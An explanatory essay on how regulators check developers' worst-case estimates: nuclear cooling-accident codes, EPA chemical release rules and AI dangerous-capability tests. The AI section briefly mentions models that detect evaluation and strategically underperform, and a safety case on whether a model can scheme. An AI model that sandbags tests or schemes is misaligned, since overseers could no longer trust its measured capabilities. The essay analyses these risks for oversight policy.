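# How regulators check worst-case risk estimates supplied by developers, from nuclear reactors to AI models

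## What a worst-case estimate is and how a regulator can check one

A worst-case estimate is a figure for the largest harm, release or loss that a hazardous technology could produce under stated assumptions. Regulators use such figures to decide whether a reactor may run, how much spill equipment an oil driller must keep ready and how much capital a bank needs. In the last few years, developers of the most capable AI models have begun to supply something comparable in the form of test results that bear on how much a model could help someone trying to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

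Usually the operator (the company that runs the plant or makes the product) works out the estimate and gives it to the regulator. This is mostly for practical reasons, since the operator has the drawings, the maintenance logs and the staff who know the equipment. It also seems fair that the company that profits from the hazard should pay for the analysis. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, similarly argues that internal teams know their own systems deeply, so outside assessors can add to their work but cannot replace it.

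The operator knows more than the regulator and benefits from a low estimate. With AI, the gap in knowledge can be extreme. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot find out for themselves which AI systems a developer uses only inside the company. They may also lack the power to demand that information until they have shown that the developer falls under their rules, even though they need the information to show this.

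*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a structural conflict of interest in which a developer races for capability, speed and market position while also judging when its own system is too risky to release. Even an honest engineer choosing between two defensible assumptions will tend to find one slightly more defensible if it would save the company a lot of money.

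### The four parts of an estimate

Nearly every worst-case estimate has four parts: a scenario (what goes wrong), input data (what is present, how much of it and where), a model (the calculation that turns the inputs into a consequence) and an acceptance limit (the worst consequence the regulator will tolerate).

Take an invented storage tank. It holds 60 tonnes of a toxic liquefied gas, and the nearest houses stand 1,000 metres away. In the scenario the tank wall splits and everything escapes within ten minutes, which is 100 kilograms a second. The model is a formula in which the gas thins out with the square of the distance, so that the danger zone reaches out to

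$$x = \sqrt{aQ/L}$$

where *Q* is the rate of release, *L* is the concentration that injures people and *a* expresses how slowly this gas mixes with the air. Suppose that comes to 1,200 metres. The houses lie inside the zone, and the tank fails.

Now let the operator get one thing wrong at a time:

- **Scenario.** The operator assumes a broken hose that leaks a tenth as fast. The zone shrinks to about 380 metres.
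- **Input data.** The records put 40 tonnes in the tank. The zone reaches 980 metres, and the tank passes by 20.
- **Model.** The formula suits a lighter gas that mixes with air twice as fast. The answer is 850 metres.
- **Acceptance limit.** The operator sets the injurious concentration four times too high and gets 600 metres.

Any one of these errors turns a fail into a pass. The error in the records has the smallest effect, changing the answer by less than a fifth, but the true distance was close enough to the houses for that to change the result. Errors can also cancel. Entering 40 tonnes into a formula that is 50% too pessimistic gives 1,200 metres, which is correct even though both the tonnage and the formula are wrong. A regulator who compared only the final numbers would miss both errors.

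### What "worst" means

The mistake about the hose did far more damage than the others, and it is the least technical. Choosing a scenario means deciding how bad "worst" is, and people use the word to mean quite different things.

A true physical maximum is a value that nothing can exceed, such as the amount the tank holds when full. A conservative estimate uses assumptions, such as a full tank, a still night and no warning, that make the result worse than the expected one. It has no particular probability. A high percentile is a point on a distribution. In a simulation of a thousand leaks, each on a different ordinary day, the 95th percentile is the distance that only 50 of them exceed.

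The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Guidelines for Exposure Assessment* (1992) distinguish three such terms for exposure to chemicals. They reserve "worst case" for a situation in which everything that can plausibly happen to raise the exposure does happen. A "bounding estimate" is a figure higher than the exposure of the most exposed person, so it can be used to show that exposure is no greater than some amount. A "reasonable worst case" is much milder. It falls between the 90th and 98th percentiles, so between 2 and 10 percent of the people concerned may have a higher exposure. The guidelines warn that writers had used "worst case" loosely and had sometimes used "reasonable worst case" to mean the same thing. EPA has since replaced the document, but its online glossary, updated in December 2025, keeps the percentile range.

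Fewer quantities have a physical maximum than one might expect. For more than 75 years, US engineers have designed high-hazard dams and nuclear plants to withstand floods from the "probable maximum precipitation", officially defined as the greatest depth of rain that is physically possible at a given place. *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found no compelling physical or statistical argument that rainfall has an upper bound. It also noted that real storms have exceeded the supposed maxima.

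Worst-case rainfall estimates rely partly on crude measurements. One record rainfall in the storm catalogs was measured in a cattle trough in Texas in 1935, and another in a mason jar at Smethport, Pennsylvania, in 1942. Analysts then decide where else such storms could have struck. The estimates for much of the eastern United States depend strongly on how far from Smethport they assume the 1942 storm could have occurred.

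The committee proposed that the estimate no longer be called a maximum and instead be defined as a depth of rain with an extremely low chance of being exceeded in any year. For today's estimates, it put that chance very roughly between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. The committee treats the choice of which probability to use as a question for society. The United States has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams, so at an annual chance of 1 in 10,000, about two a year would face catastrophic failure.

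Regulators who ask for a worst case almost always get a severe case that somebody chose, because it is always possible to imagine something worse. A tank could split, and the tank beside it could split too, on the day of a school fair, with the wind blowing towards the fair and the siren out of order. All of this could happen, but a regulator who insisted on designs that survive it would never license anything. Regulators also need a case that different operators can calculate in the same way. Somebody therefore has to decide which misfortunes to include, and that decision is a judgement about acceptable risk, even if it appears in the file as engineering.

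### Four ways to check

A regulator can make that judgement itself by using a **prescribed scenario**. The rule states that the whole tank empties in ten minutes on a still night, and the operator only works out the consequences, so it can no longer argue for the hose. The rule can also fix the acceptance limit and parts of the model, but it does not address the 40 tonnes. If the prescribed case is too mild for some site, every operator who follows the rule there will underestimate the worst case while still complying.

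**Document review** means reading the operator's data, assumptions and reasoning without producing a separate estimate. EPA's 1992 guidelines list questions for reviewers that illustrate what this can catch. One is whether the assessor missed a route of exposure. The guidelines give the example of soil contaminated with PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals, where an assessor might count skin contact but forget the dust that people breathe and the fish they catch downstream. Another is whether the assessor read "not detected" as "absent", when it means only that any amount present was too small for the instrument to detect. A third is whether anybody checked the arithmetic and unit conversions, which people apparently overlook "more often than one might expect".

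A careful reviewer can find faults in the scenario, the data and the model, and can question the limit too. But according to the guidelines, the reviewer can often tell only whether a flaw raises or lowers the estimate. The reviewer also sees only documents. If every document lists 40 tonnes in the tank, the tank passes review even if it holds more. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same weakness in AI reviews: reading a test's design will not reveal errors that appear only when the test runs, and documents describe the safeguards a developer intended, which may differ from the ones in operation.

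Reviewers can still find a good deal by reading a developer's argument. Google DeepMind argued in a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use) that an AI model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports important gaps in it, which the outside reviewers attribute more to the immaturity of the field than to the company.

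In a **re-derivation**, the regulator calculates the estimate itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has maintained its own computer codes for this purpose for decades, and NRC's *Independent Confirmatory Calculations* describes them. One code, TRACE, simulates a reactor that loses its cooling water, and staff can compare the result with legal limits such as the maximum temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel. Another, MELCOR, follows a severe accident further and estimates how much radioactive material escapes. Staff also run sensitivity studies to see which factors affect the result most, so they know where to concentrate the rest of the review.

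Re-derivation is the best way to find a bad formula, but it finds bad data only when the regulator has better data. Even the NRC relies on others for some of this data. For new types of fuel, it is seeking material properties and validation data from the Department of Energy, the power industry's research institute and the fuel vendors themselves. In the example of the hypothetical tank, a regulator who put the operator's figure of 40 tonnes into a perfect formula would still get 980 metres and approve the estimate. Re-derivation can also miss a bad scenario if the regulator recalculates only the accident that the operator submitted, without considering others.

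A **re-test** measures the thing itself again. An inspector with a gauge would find the missing 20 tonnes in an afternoon, which nobody could do by reading or calculating from the same records. But the inspector cannot test the worst case, since nobody will split the tank to see how far the gas drifts. A re-test can check much more of an estimate for a car's exhaust or an AI model's abilities, because most of that estimate is measurement.

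Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessors who re-run a developer's tests, usually those with results that are surprising or close to a threshold. They sometimes find coding mistakes, biased scoring, or scores that change when someone rewords a question slightly. Doing this properly may require a near-identical version of the AI model and a full record of the original procedure, both of which are often hard to get. Re-running a test also does not correct a poor choice of what to measure, such as testing knowledge of textbook biology instead of the ability to make a weapon.

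Neither recalculating an estimate nor re-testing it changes the acceptance limit, which matters for AI because developers have largely set their own limits. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define the metrics and criteria, whereas at present they may only be allowed to validate the company's choices.

### Independent of what?

Regulators and companies both like to call a check independent, and the word covers at least four separate things.

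Independence of people means that the checkers neither work for the operator nor expect to. Brundage and colleagues worry about groupthink inside close-knit teams, and they propose cooling-off periods for anyone who moves between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. Independence of money concerns who pays the checkers, since an auditor paid by the company it audits can lose that company's business over an unfavorable audit. They therefore also propose disclosure of financial ties and standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor.

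The independence of a checker's data depends on how much the checker takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from level 1, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to level 4, where they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level 1 and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

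Independence of method means using a different model or a different test. The paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) explains why a check should have both an independent method and separate data: a checker that shares the developer's assumptions or data will fail in the same ways.

Checks often have some kinds of independence but not others. A civil servant who runs the operator's formula on the operator's records is independent in person and in pay, but will reproduce any mistakes in the formula or records. Frontier Model Forum accepts that a developer's own employees can carry out an open-ended assessment if they are separate enough from the team that ran the original tests. Those employees may use a new method, but the developer still pays them. Data and method determine which errors a check can find, while the people involved and who pays them have more to do with whether anyone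 wants to find those errors and whether the findings are disclosed.

### Estimates about AI models

The AI counterpart of the tank calculation is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether an AI model can substantially help someone cause severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. A biological test may include questions about the laboratory steps that experts regard as bottlenecks in making a weapon. A cyber test may include "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system. The developer compares the results with a threshold, and if the model crosses it, the developer is supposed to apply safeguards under its own safety framework.

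All four parts of the chain are present. The scenario is the attacker the developer has in mind. The data are the test scores, which depend on elicitation (the effort testers put into getting the most out of an AI model). An argument from scores to real-world help replaces the formula. This argument is usually the weakest part, since skill at capture-the-flag puzzles may not carry over to attacking a real network. The threshold serves as the acceptance limit.

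There is disagreement about how much such tests can establish. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) accepts that they are often adequate for narrow claims about what an AI model can do, but argues that they cannot show that a model's catastrophic capability is bounded. As with rainfall, the measurements record only what has happened so far, while the claim is about what cannot happen.

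Another difficulty is that some of the things regulators test, unlike rain or a tank, can change in response to the test. A bank that knows the formula in its regulator's test may rearrange its holdings to do well on that formula. Software in a car may detect the conditions of a laboratory test and run the engine differently during it. An AI model may detect signs that it is being evaluated, and Brundage and colleagues expect strategic underperformance to become more likely as AI systems grow more capable. This problem affects re-tests most directly, because they rely on the product behaving the same way for the tester as for anyone else. Prescribed scenarios have a simpler form of the same weakness, because the operator can read the rule and prepare for that one case.

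## Reactor cooling accidents: the US regulator's own calculations

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so a loss of cooling water can severely damage the core even after the reactor shuts down. US operators must calculate how hot the fuel would get in such a loss-of-coolant accident, and the NRC can redo the calculation with its own computer codes.

### From the broken pipe to the temperature limit

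In a pressurized water reactor, the most common type in the United States, water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure flows past thousands of thin metal tubes packed with uranium pellets. Engineers call the tube wall the cladding. If the largest pipe breaks clean through, most of the water flashes to steam and escapes through the break within about half a minute. The chain reaction stops because it needs water to slow its neutrons. But before the break, the middle of each pellet was hundreds of degrees hotter than its edge. With hardly any water left to carry that stored heat away, it spreads outwards and heats the cladding. Radioactive decay adds more heat, at first at about 6 or 7% of the reactor's full power.

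As the pressure falls, tanks of emergency water empty into the reactor, and then pumps supply more. Some of this water runs straight out of the break. The rest fills the bottom of the vessel and moves up through the core, producing steam and droplets that start to cool the upper parts of the tubes before the water reaches them. The cladding temperature therefore rises, peaks and falls, usually within a few minutes.

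The federal rule 10 CFR 50.46 caps the peak cladding temperature at 2,200°F (1,204°C). The cladding is a zirconium alloy that reacts with hot steam, releasing hydrogen and heat, and the heat speeds up the reaction. The reaction also leaves the metal brittle enough to shatter when cold water reaches it. The rule also limits how much of the cladding may oxidize and how much hydrogen may form, and it requires that the core stay in a shape that water can cool. Operators have to analyse breaks of many sizes, up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe, so the rule specifies much of the scenario, as EPA's does for chemical plants.

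### Padded and realistic models

The older method of calculating the peak comes from Appendix K to the same regulations and requires several conservative assumptions. The operator must assume that the reactor starts at 102% of its licensed power and that decay heat is 20% above the values in a 1971 draft standard from the American Nuclear Society. The operator must also base the calculation on the amount of past fuel use that gives the hottest cladding.

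This padding keeps arguments short because nobody can negotiate the 20%, but the total padding in the result is unknown. If an operator calculates a peak of 2,150°F, the actual peak might be 50 degrees below the limit or several hundred.

In 1988 the NRC amended 50.46 to allow a second way to calculate the accident. An operator may use a realistic model of its most likely course, if it also works out how uncertain the result is and shows a high probability of staying within the limits. Under NRC guidance, 95% is high enough. Operators liked this because the peak temperature from a realistic model is usually lower, and the difference can justify running the reactor at higher power. Both methods are still allowed, and the NRC still treated 50.46 and Appendix K as the governing rules in a recent safety evaluation.

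### Why 59 runs can be enough

A realistic analysis must turn dozens of uncertain inputs into one figure. Many operators simulate the accident repeatedly, drawing a random value for each input every time and recording the peak temperature. When engineers adopted this method, a single run could take many hours, so they wanted to know the minimum number of runs they needed.

Call *T* the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. Any one run has a 0.95 chance of staying below *T*. If the runs are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each run:

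$$0.95^{58} = 0.0510 \qquad 0.95^{59} = 0.0485$$

So with 59 runs, there is less than a 5% chance that every result falls short of *T*. The engineer can take the highest of the 59 results and say, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as high as the 95th percentile. The method is attractive because this holds regardless of the number of uncertain inputs or the shape of the distribution. It is based on work by the statistician Samuel Wilks in 1941. Bounding several quantities together takes more runs. Westinghouse's ASTRUM method uses 124 because it covers peak temperature and two measures of oxidation.

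If the highest temperature in the 59 runs is 2,050°F, the operator has good reason to think that 19 accidents in 20 would peak below that, but the calculation doesn't limit how hot the twentieth could get. Ken Geelhood, of the government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, said in a briefing that if an analyst combines the worst value of everything, down to the smallest tube and the biggest pellets, the calculated gas pressure inside a fuel rod can be far above the 95/95 figure (NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Thermal Hydraulic Phenomena Subcommittee*, 2013). Graham Wallis, a consultant to the committee, concluded that the regulator has to choose "a perfect storm or big storm or a 95 percent storm".

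The arithmetic is sound, but the result holds only if the draws are independent and the model is correct. An operator who secretly ran ten sets of 59 and submitted the set with the lowest maximum would have a 39% chance of submitting a figure below the 95th percentile, while still reporting 95% confidence. It therefore matters who picks the random numbers and whether anyone discards a set.

An error in the model is more serious, because more runs won't reveal it. If the code leaves out something that adds 100 degrees, all 59 results will be 100 degrees too low, including the highest. More runs also won't reveal errors in the ranges from which the computer draws its inputs. The reasoning also holds only if the thing being sampled behaves the same way when no one is sampling it, which is true of uranium but may not be true of an AI model.

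### The NRC's second calculation

NRC staff can check whether a model is wrong by running a different one. NRC describes a process in which several computer codes pass results to one another. FAST, which merged the older codes FRAPCON and FRAPTRAN, calculates the temperature, pressure and deformation of the fuel over its life. TRACE, which simulates cooling accidents, uses those results as its starting conditions, and SCALE supplies the decay heat. For accidents in which the core melts, MELCOR estimates the release of radioactive material, and another program converts that estimate into radiation doses to people.

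Staff also have to show that their own code suits the accident in question. Yarsky, an NRC researcher, did this in *Applicability of TRACE/PARCS to MELLLA+ BWR ATWS Analyses* (2011) for accidents in which a boiling water reactor, running at up to 120% of its original power with reduced water flow, fails to shut down. Yarsky ranked the relevant physical processes, confirmed that the code could represent each important one, and compared its predictions with experiments. Agreement was reasonable or excellent for all the top-ranked processes. An operator's model has to pass a similar test.

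A safety regulator can easily build extra caution into its own codes without anyone deciding to, as a 2009 NRC study of the agency's fuel codes explains. The regulations use conservatism to cover uncertainty, so the people who write auditing tools tend to build it in too. The study aimed to find this bias and remove it from the codes, while leaving the conservatism in the regulations alone. The stated reason was that analysts need to compare a code's predictions with measurements, such as readings from a thermometer in the middle of a fuel pellet.

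The second reason is that disagreements are easier to interpret when the regulator's code is realistic. Suppose the operator calculates 2,100°F and the regulator 2,180°F. If the regulator's code is realistic, the 80-degree difference is a reason to look for a mistake. If the code's assumptions are pessimistic by an unknown amount, the difference may mean nothing, and people who have learned to ignore such differences could miss a real 80-degree mistake. An assumption can also overstate the danger in one result and understate it in another, which turned out to matter a great deal for the fuel codes.

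### The heat that older codes missed

Uranium fuel conducts heat less well as it ages. Radiation damages the pellet's structure, waste atoms accumulate in it and cracks form. In a simplified pellet that produces heat evenly, the difference in temperature between the centre and the edge is

$$\Delta T = \frac{q}{4\pi k}$$

where *q* is the heat produced per metre of rod and *k* is the conductivity. At 20 kilowatts per metre and a conductivity of 3 watts per metre per degree, the centre is about 530°C hotter than the edge. Let the conductivity fall by a fifth and the difference grows to about 660°C, with the reactor at the same power. All that extra heat is waiting to flow into the cladding when the water goes.

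Fuel vendors left this loss out of the codes they developed around the early 1980s. The omission was partly excusable because, according to the 2013 NRC briefing, the temperature measurements then available came from fuel with a burnup of no more than about 40 gigawatt-days per tonne (burnup is the energy the fuel has released). High-burnup measurements began to arrive only in the 1990s, from instrumented rods at the Halden research reactor in Norway.

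What the vendors did have was plenty of data on gas. Fission produces gases that seep out of the pellets, faster when the pellets are hot, and a laboratory can measure the total by puncturing a used rod. Paul Clifford of the NRC explained how this hid the problem. A code that calculated temperatures too low would also predict too little gas. Its developers would then raise the rate at which gas moves through the fuel, which is hard to measure directly, until the predictions matched the punctured rods. In simplified form, the gas moves at a rate

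$$R = A e^{-B/T}$$

where *T* is the absolute temperature, *B* expresses how strongly the rate depends on heat, and *A* is the number the developers can adjust. With *B* at 20,000, a code that puts the fuel at 1,350 kelvins when it is really at 1,500 needs an *A* about 4.4 times too large to get the right amount of gas.

The gas predictions matched experiment very well, but only because errors cancelled, as the pessimistic formula and the missing tonnes did in the invented storage tank. A reviewer who saw only the gas comparisons would not have noticed. The errors stopped cancelling when someone used the code's fuel temperature as the starting point for calculating a cooling accident.

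The NRC's own code, FRAPCON, accounted for the loss of conductivity in used fuel before the vendors' codes did. Researchers published conductivity measurements on simulated used fuel in 1992 and a revised model in 1996, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory added that model to FRAPCON in 1997. Later laser measurements on real irradiated fuel showed a larger loss, and the laboratory updated the code again in 2003.

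Yet the NRC did not formally notify the industry until October 2009, when it warned that safety analyses that left out the effect could be less conservative than people thought, and in particular that peak cladding temperatures could be higher. The *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Vendor Inspection Report of Westinghouse Electric Company* (2019) recounts that Westinghouse looked at its data and concluded that its plants were safe to run because very conservative assumptions elsewhere in the analyses left enough margin.

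In December 2011 Westinghouse told the NRC that, in an analysis for one plant, the effect could raise the peak by more than 100°F. The NRC counts an error of 50°F as significant. It issued another notice within the month, and on 16 February 2012 it wrote to the operators of 11 reactors that used Westinghouse's realistic methods and had reported peaks above 2,000°F. An extra 100 or 200 degrees could take these reactors to the limit or past it. In a press release, the NRC gave the operators until 19 March to answer and said that staff would otherwise recommend restrictions on operation. Lyon (2012) wrote in *10 CFR 50.54(f) Letter Courtesy Copies RE Thermal Conductivity Degradation* that staff would use the answers to decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke licenses.

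Some reactors had been operating with very little margin below the temperature limit. In 2001, Beaver Valley Power Station's *10 CFR 50.46 Report of Changes or Errors in ECCS Evaluation Models* put the peak temperatures for its two units, both later among the 11, at 2,167°F and 2,153°F. A model without the padding of Appendix K has less room to absorb an omission like this one. This is a drawback of the 1988 reform, and a reason to want a second calculation wherever an operator uses such a model.

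By February 2013 the NRC had received 50 to 60 reports. Chris Jackson of the NRC told the advisory committee that the estimated effects ranged from little or nothing to 200 or 300 degrees.

For some plants, the corrected peak temperature exceeded the 2,200°F limit. Westinghouse's customers then took credit for an effect that their earlier calculations had left out. Heavily used fuel produces less power than fresh fuel, so the rods with the worst conductivity are seldom the ones producing the most power. The NRC inspectors reported that every plant was below the limit once this credit was included. They accepted the credit as real because Westinghouse had derived it from each plant's recent fuel designs.

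The physical reasoning is reasonable, but the inspectors checked it by interviewing staff and reading a limited sample of documents. It is also a little troubling that the extra margin was identified only when it was needed. The NRC handled this better in the license for St. Lucie 2 in Florida. It set tighter limits on the power that rods may produce as they age and required a check at every refuelling, so the operator has to keep the reactor within the favourable assumption.

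### What the NRC's code contributed

Researchers discovered the effect through laboratory measurements and experiments in the Halden reactor, not through FRAPCON. Westinghouse supplied the figure that prompted the letters to the 11 reactors. The NRC had a working model that already included the effect, and staff who understood it well enough to see what the vendors' codes lacked.

The NRC used both when operators applied to raise their reactors' power. In one review, an applicant had used a code that ignored the effect, then adjusted its fuel temperatures to fit the Halden data. The NRC ran FRAPCON to confirm that the adjusted analysis was satisfactory. Joy Rempe, a member of the advisory committee, said in 2013 that without FRAPCON the members would not have had much confidence in the vendors' explanations. Sam Armijo, another member, said relying on the vendors' codes alone would make him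 nervous.

However, the vendors' inaccurate codes stayed in use after the NRC had a better one. Twelve years passed between the 1997 version of FRAPCON and the first notice, and several more before the vendors had replaced their codes. Clifford attributed the problem to the use of old codes far outside the conditions for which they had supporting data. The NRC contributed by allowing burnup of up to 62 gigawatt-days per tonne. Clifford conceded that, if the data at the time reached only 40, one lesson might be that the agency should have refused to allow it.

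Withdrawing approval was difficult too. Plants' operating licenses cite the old codes by name, operators use them at every refuelling, and a federal rule against "backfitting" requires the NRC to justify new demands on plants it has already licensed. Replacing a code also takes years. Harrison, a GE-Hitachi vice president, told the NRC in 2012 that the company would start using its corrected code for fuel designs that autumn. Westinghouse took longer. Some of its customers promised new analyses for 2015 to 2017, but they could change those dates, and in 2016 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was still reviewing the company's new realistic method (*Topical Report WCAP-16996-P, Volumes I, II and III, Revision 1*).

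Staff sorted the cases by the size of the effect while they waited. Jackson said a 20-degree effect was no reason to force a plant to act before 2016 or 2017, but a 200-degree effect might be. That seems sensible, though it means some operators ran for years on analyses they knew contained an error.

To avoid a repeat, the NRC attached a condition to its approval of GE's new code. Every five years, the company must report any new data and show that the code's predictions and stated uncertainties still hold. Armijo feared this would produce a great deal of trivial paperwork. William Shack replied that the condition put responsibility on the vendors, where it belonged. Michael Corradini raised a perhaps better objection, that a prompt warning achieves little if approving and adopting a replacement still takes 10 or 15 years. Clifford agreed that the condition solved only half the problem.

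### How independent is the second calculation?

Operators have long complained that NRC oversight is slow, expensive and too focused on minor matters. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1994 study for the utilities, which found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, raising the price of electricity and drawing resources away from safety. The NRC's second calculations are harder to blame for much of this, because the agency uses them selectively and few people work on them. In 2013 Ben Parks, an NRC engineer, put the group working on these accident methods at about 20 staff and contractors. That figure excludes the decades of work on the codes and the experiments behind them, which would cost a new regulator far more.

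The objection about shared data is more serious. Geelhood told the committee that only Halden could measure fuel temperature, and all the data used to check FRAPCON's temperature predictions came from there. Vendors also used Halden data, sometimes from private tests. Thermometers drift inside a reactor, and Halden informally estimated that its readings were accurate to within 50°C. If the readings were all wrong in the same direction, the NRC's and vendors' calculations could agree with each other and still be wrong.

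Clifford replied that a large error in temperature would show up elsewhere, for example in the gas release. But the vendors' codes had matched the gas data for years while calculating temperatures that were too low. The laser measurements on irradiated fuel are a better answer because they test the conductivity by a different method. They give FRAPCON support that the vendors' codes lacked earlier, when a good match to one quantity was taken as evidence that everything else was right.

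The accident codes also share some ancestry. Westinghouse's WCOBRA/TRAC descends from a code that Pacific Northwest Laboratory made by combining two others, one of them a version of TRAC. The NRC's TRACE also comes from the TRAC family, as its full name, TRAC/RELAP Advanced Computational Engine, indicates. The two codes are not copies, since Westinghouse uses a different model for the reactor vessel, and both are tested against experiments. Still, related codes may agree because they share an old mistake. The conductivity case was a disagreement, which reveals an error or a different assumption on one side, so it gives less reassurance about errors that both sides might have inherited.

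### The 2026 proposal to rely on other departments' tests

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, told the NRC to review all its rules and speed up its work. More than 25 rulemakings were under way as a result by July 2026, according to Longstreth and colleagues. In April, NRC (2026) proposed one that would give companies a clearer route to use information from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War (formerly Defense) has already authorized and tested. The NRC is "going to build on that work, not repeat it", said Jeremy Bowen, who heads its Office of Advanced Reactors.

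There is a good case for this proposal. A running reactor provides measurements, and the conductivity affair shows that these can be more useful than another round of modelling. Repeating a competent review can take months and find nothing. The applicant must still address every difference between the tested design and the commercial one, and the NRC would rely on the earlier work only as far as the applicant shows that it meets the licensing requirements.

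The first argument against relying on the Department of Energy's earlier reviews is that the NRC would lose some of the independence Congress intended, even if every reviewer is honest. Congress created the NRC in the 1970s because the Atomic Energy Commission had been both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The promotional work went to a predecessor of the Department of Energy. Longstreth and colleagues favour faster licensing and see signs that recent reforms are working, but they also warn that overcorrection could damage public confidence and end up slowing new reactors.

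Outside scrutiny may shrink at the same time. The industry's trade association, NEI, reports in *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews* that NRC staff expect most applications to raise a reactor's power will not go to the advisory committee. The committee found the conductivity problem at one plant after another in such reviews before it asked for the 2013 briefing.

A demonstration also tests only part of what matters for this purpose. As with the invented tank, nobody will break a working reactor's main pipe to see what happens, so somebody still has to check the calculation. A demonstration can also miss slow changes in the fuel. Shack pointed out that a test rod at Halden needed seven or eight years of irradiation. The administration wanted several new reactors to achieve their first chain reaction by 4 July 2026, but a reactor that met that date would probably have no heavily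 used fuel to examine until the 2030s.

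## Chemical plants: a worst case fixed by rule

A reactor operator still has to defend a long accident calculation, even with the conservative assumptions that Appendix K requires. For chemical plants, EPA has fixed so much of the scenario that many operators can find their worst case with one division and a printed table.

EPA adopted the Risk Management Program rule, Part 68 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in 1996 under the Clean Air Act. It covers sites that hold more than a threshold quantity of a listed toxic or flammable substance. These sites include refineries, water treatment works and food plants that use ammonia for refrigeration. Each site must submit a risk management plan that states how far a worst-case release would reach.

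Regulators set no upper limit on this distance, unlike a reactor's peak temperature, so a plant whose gas cloud could reach a city may keep operating. But a process whose worst case reaches no members of the public can qualify for the lightest of three sets of requirements, so some operators have a reason to want a shorter distance.

### What the operator must assume

EPA defines the worst case as the release of the largest quantity of a substance from a single vessel or pipe failure that results in the greatest distance to a set endpoint. Operators do not have to consider what might cause the failure or how likely it is, according to EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009).

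In the rule's worst case, a toxic gas escapes over ten minutes, at ground level, into a wind of 1.5 metres per second. The air is in "stability class F", typical of a clear, calm night when gas mixes upwards very slowly. The temperature is the highest daily maximum of the past three years, or 25°C for operators who use EPA's tables. The endpoint is a concentration listed in the rule, below which a short exposure should not cause serious injury. For chlorine it is 3 parts per million. For a flammable substance, the whole quantity forms a cloud and explodes, and the endpoint is a pressure wave of 1 pound per square inch, enough to shatter windows and partly demolish houses.

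An operator may assume milder weather only if local records show that the air was never that still in the previous three years, according to FindLaw's copy of the regulation. A smaller quantity than the biggest tank holds becomes the worst case if it would reach further beyond the site because it is hotter, under higher pressure or closer to the fence.

In the worst-case estimate, the operator may count passive safety equipment, such as a dike around a tank or a building that encloses it, if the equipment would survive the accident and still work. The operator may count equipment that has to switch on, such as an automatic shut-off valve or a water spray, only in the "alternative scenarios". These are milder accidents, such as a split transfer hose, that the plan must also describe.

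Passive equipment can greatly reduce the worst-case distance. In one of EPA's examples, a refrigerated tank holds 50,000 pounds of liquid chlorine. If it all escaped as a gas over ten minutes, the release rate would be 5,000 pounds a minute, and EPA's table gives a distance of 14 miles in open country. But if a dike of 275 square feet catches the liquid, the chlorine evaporates at only 73 pounds a minute, and the distance falls to 1.8 miles.

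### Ninety tons of chlorine

Chlorine commonly travels in railcars that hold 90 US tons, or 180,000 pounds, liquefied under pressure. The operator divides by ten minutes:

$$\frac{180{,}000}{10} = 18{,}000 \text{ pounds per minute}$$

The nearest row in EPA's chlorine table is 20,000. For an urban site, one with many obstacles such as buildings or trees, that row gives a distance of 14 miles (23 km). For a rural site it gives more than 25 miles, which the operator reports as 25 because the table stops there.

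The same table shows what happens when one assumption changes:

| Assumption | Pounds per minute | Rural distance (miles) | Urban distance (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the rule requires | 18,000 | 25 (the maximum) | 14 |
| A closed building holds back 45% of the flow | 9,900 | 20 | 9.9 |
| A written procedure limits the vessel to 60 tons | 12,000 | 20 | 9.9 |
| The release takes an hour (not allowed) | 3,000 | 11 | 5.4 |

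Distance grows roughly with the square root of the release rate, as it did for the invented tank, so even a large cut in the quantity shortens the distance only moderately. The third row reflects the rule's use of the most that a vessel holds under the site's written procedures, rather than its full capacity. A written limit on the quantity can therefore shorten the reported distance as much as putting the vessel inside a building.

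A change in the physics can matter more than any of these. A ten-minute gas release in a wind of 1.5 metres per second makes a cloud about 900 metres long. Far downwind, the cloud behaves more like a single puff than a steady plume, so it also spreads lengthwise and thins out faster. In *Technical Background Document for Offsite Consequence Analysis*, Kaiser, Price and Urdaneta (1999) explained how they produced the chlorine table for EPA and also modelled the 90-ton release as a puff. Treated this way, it reaches about 3 miles at an urban site and 9 at a rural one.

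The distance also depends on how readily chlorine sticks to soil and plants. For a one-ton cylinder at a rural site, raising the assumed deposition rate from 0.3 to 1 centimetre per second cut the distance from 36,000 feet to 16,000. Both rates lie within the range found in experiments on similar gases. After setting aside the most pessimistic results, Kaiser and colleagues chose the higher rate because it gave answers near the middle of the range. EPA's worst case therefore combines very pessimistic assumptions about the weather with fairly moderate ones about the physics. Kaiser and colleagues put the uncertainty at a factor of two to three in either direction, so the 14-mile distance could be anywhere from about 5 to 40 miles.

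### Checking the number

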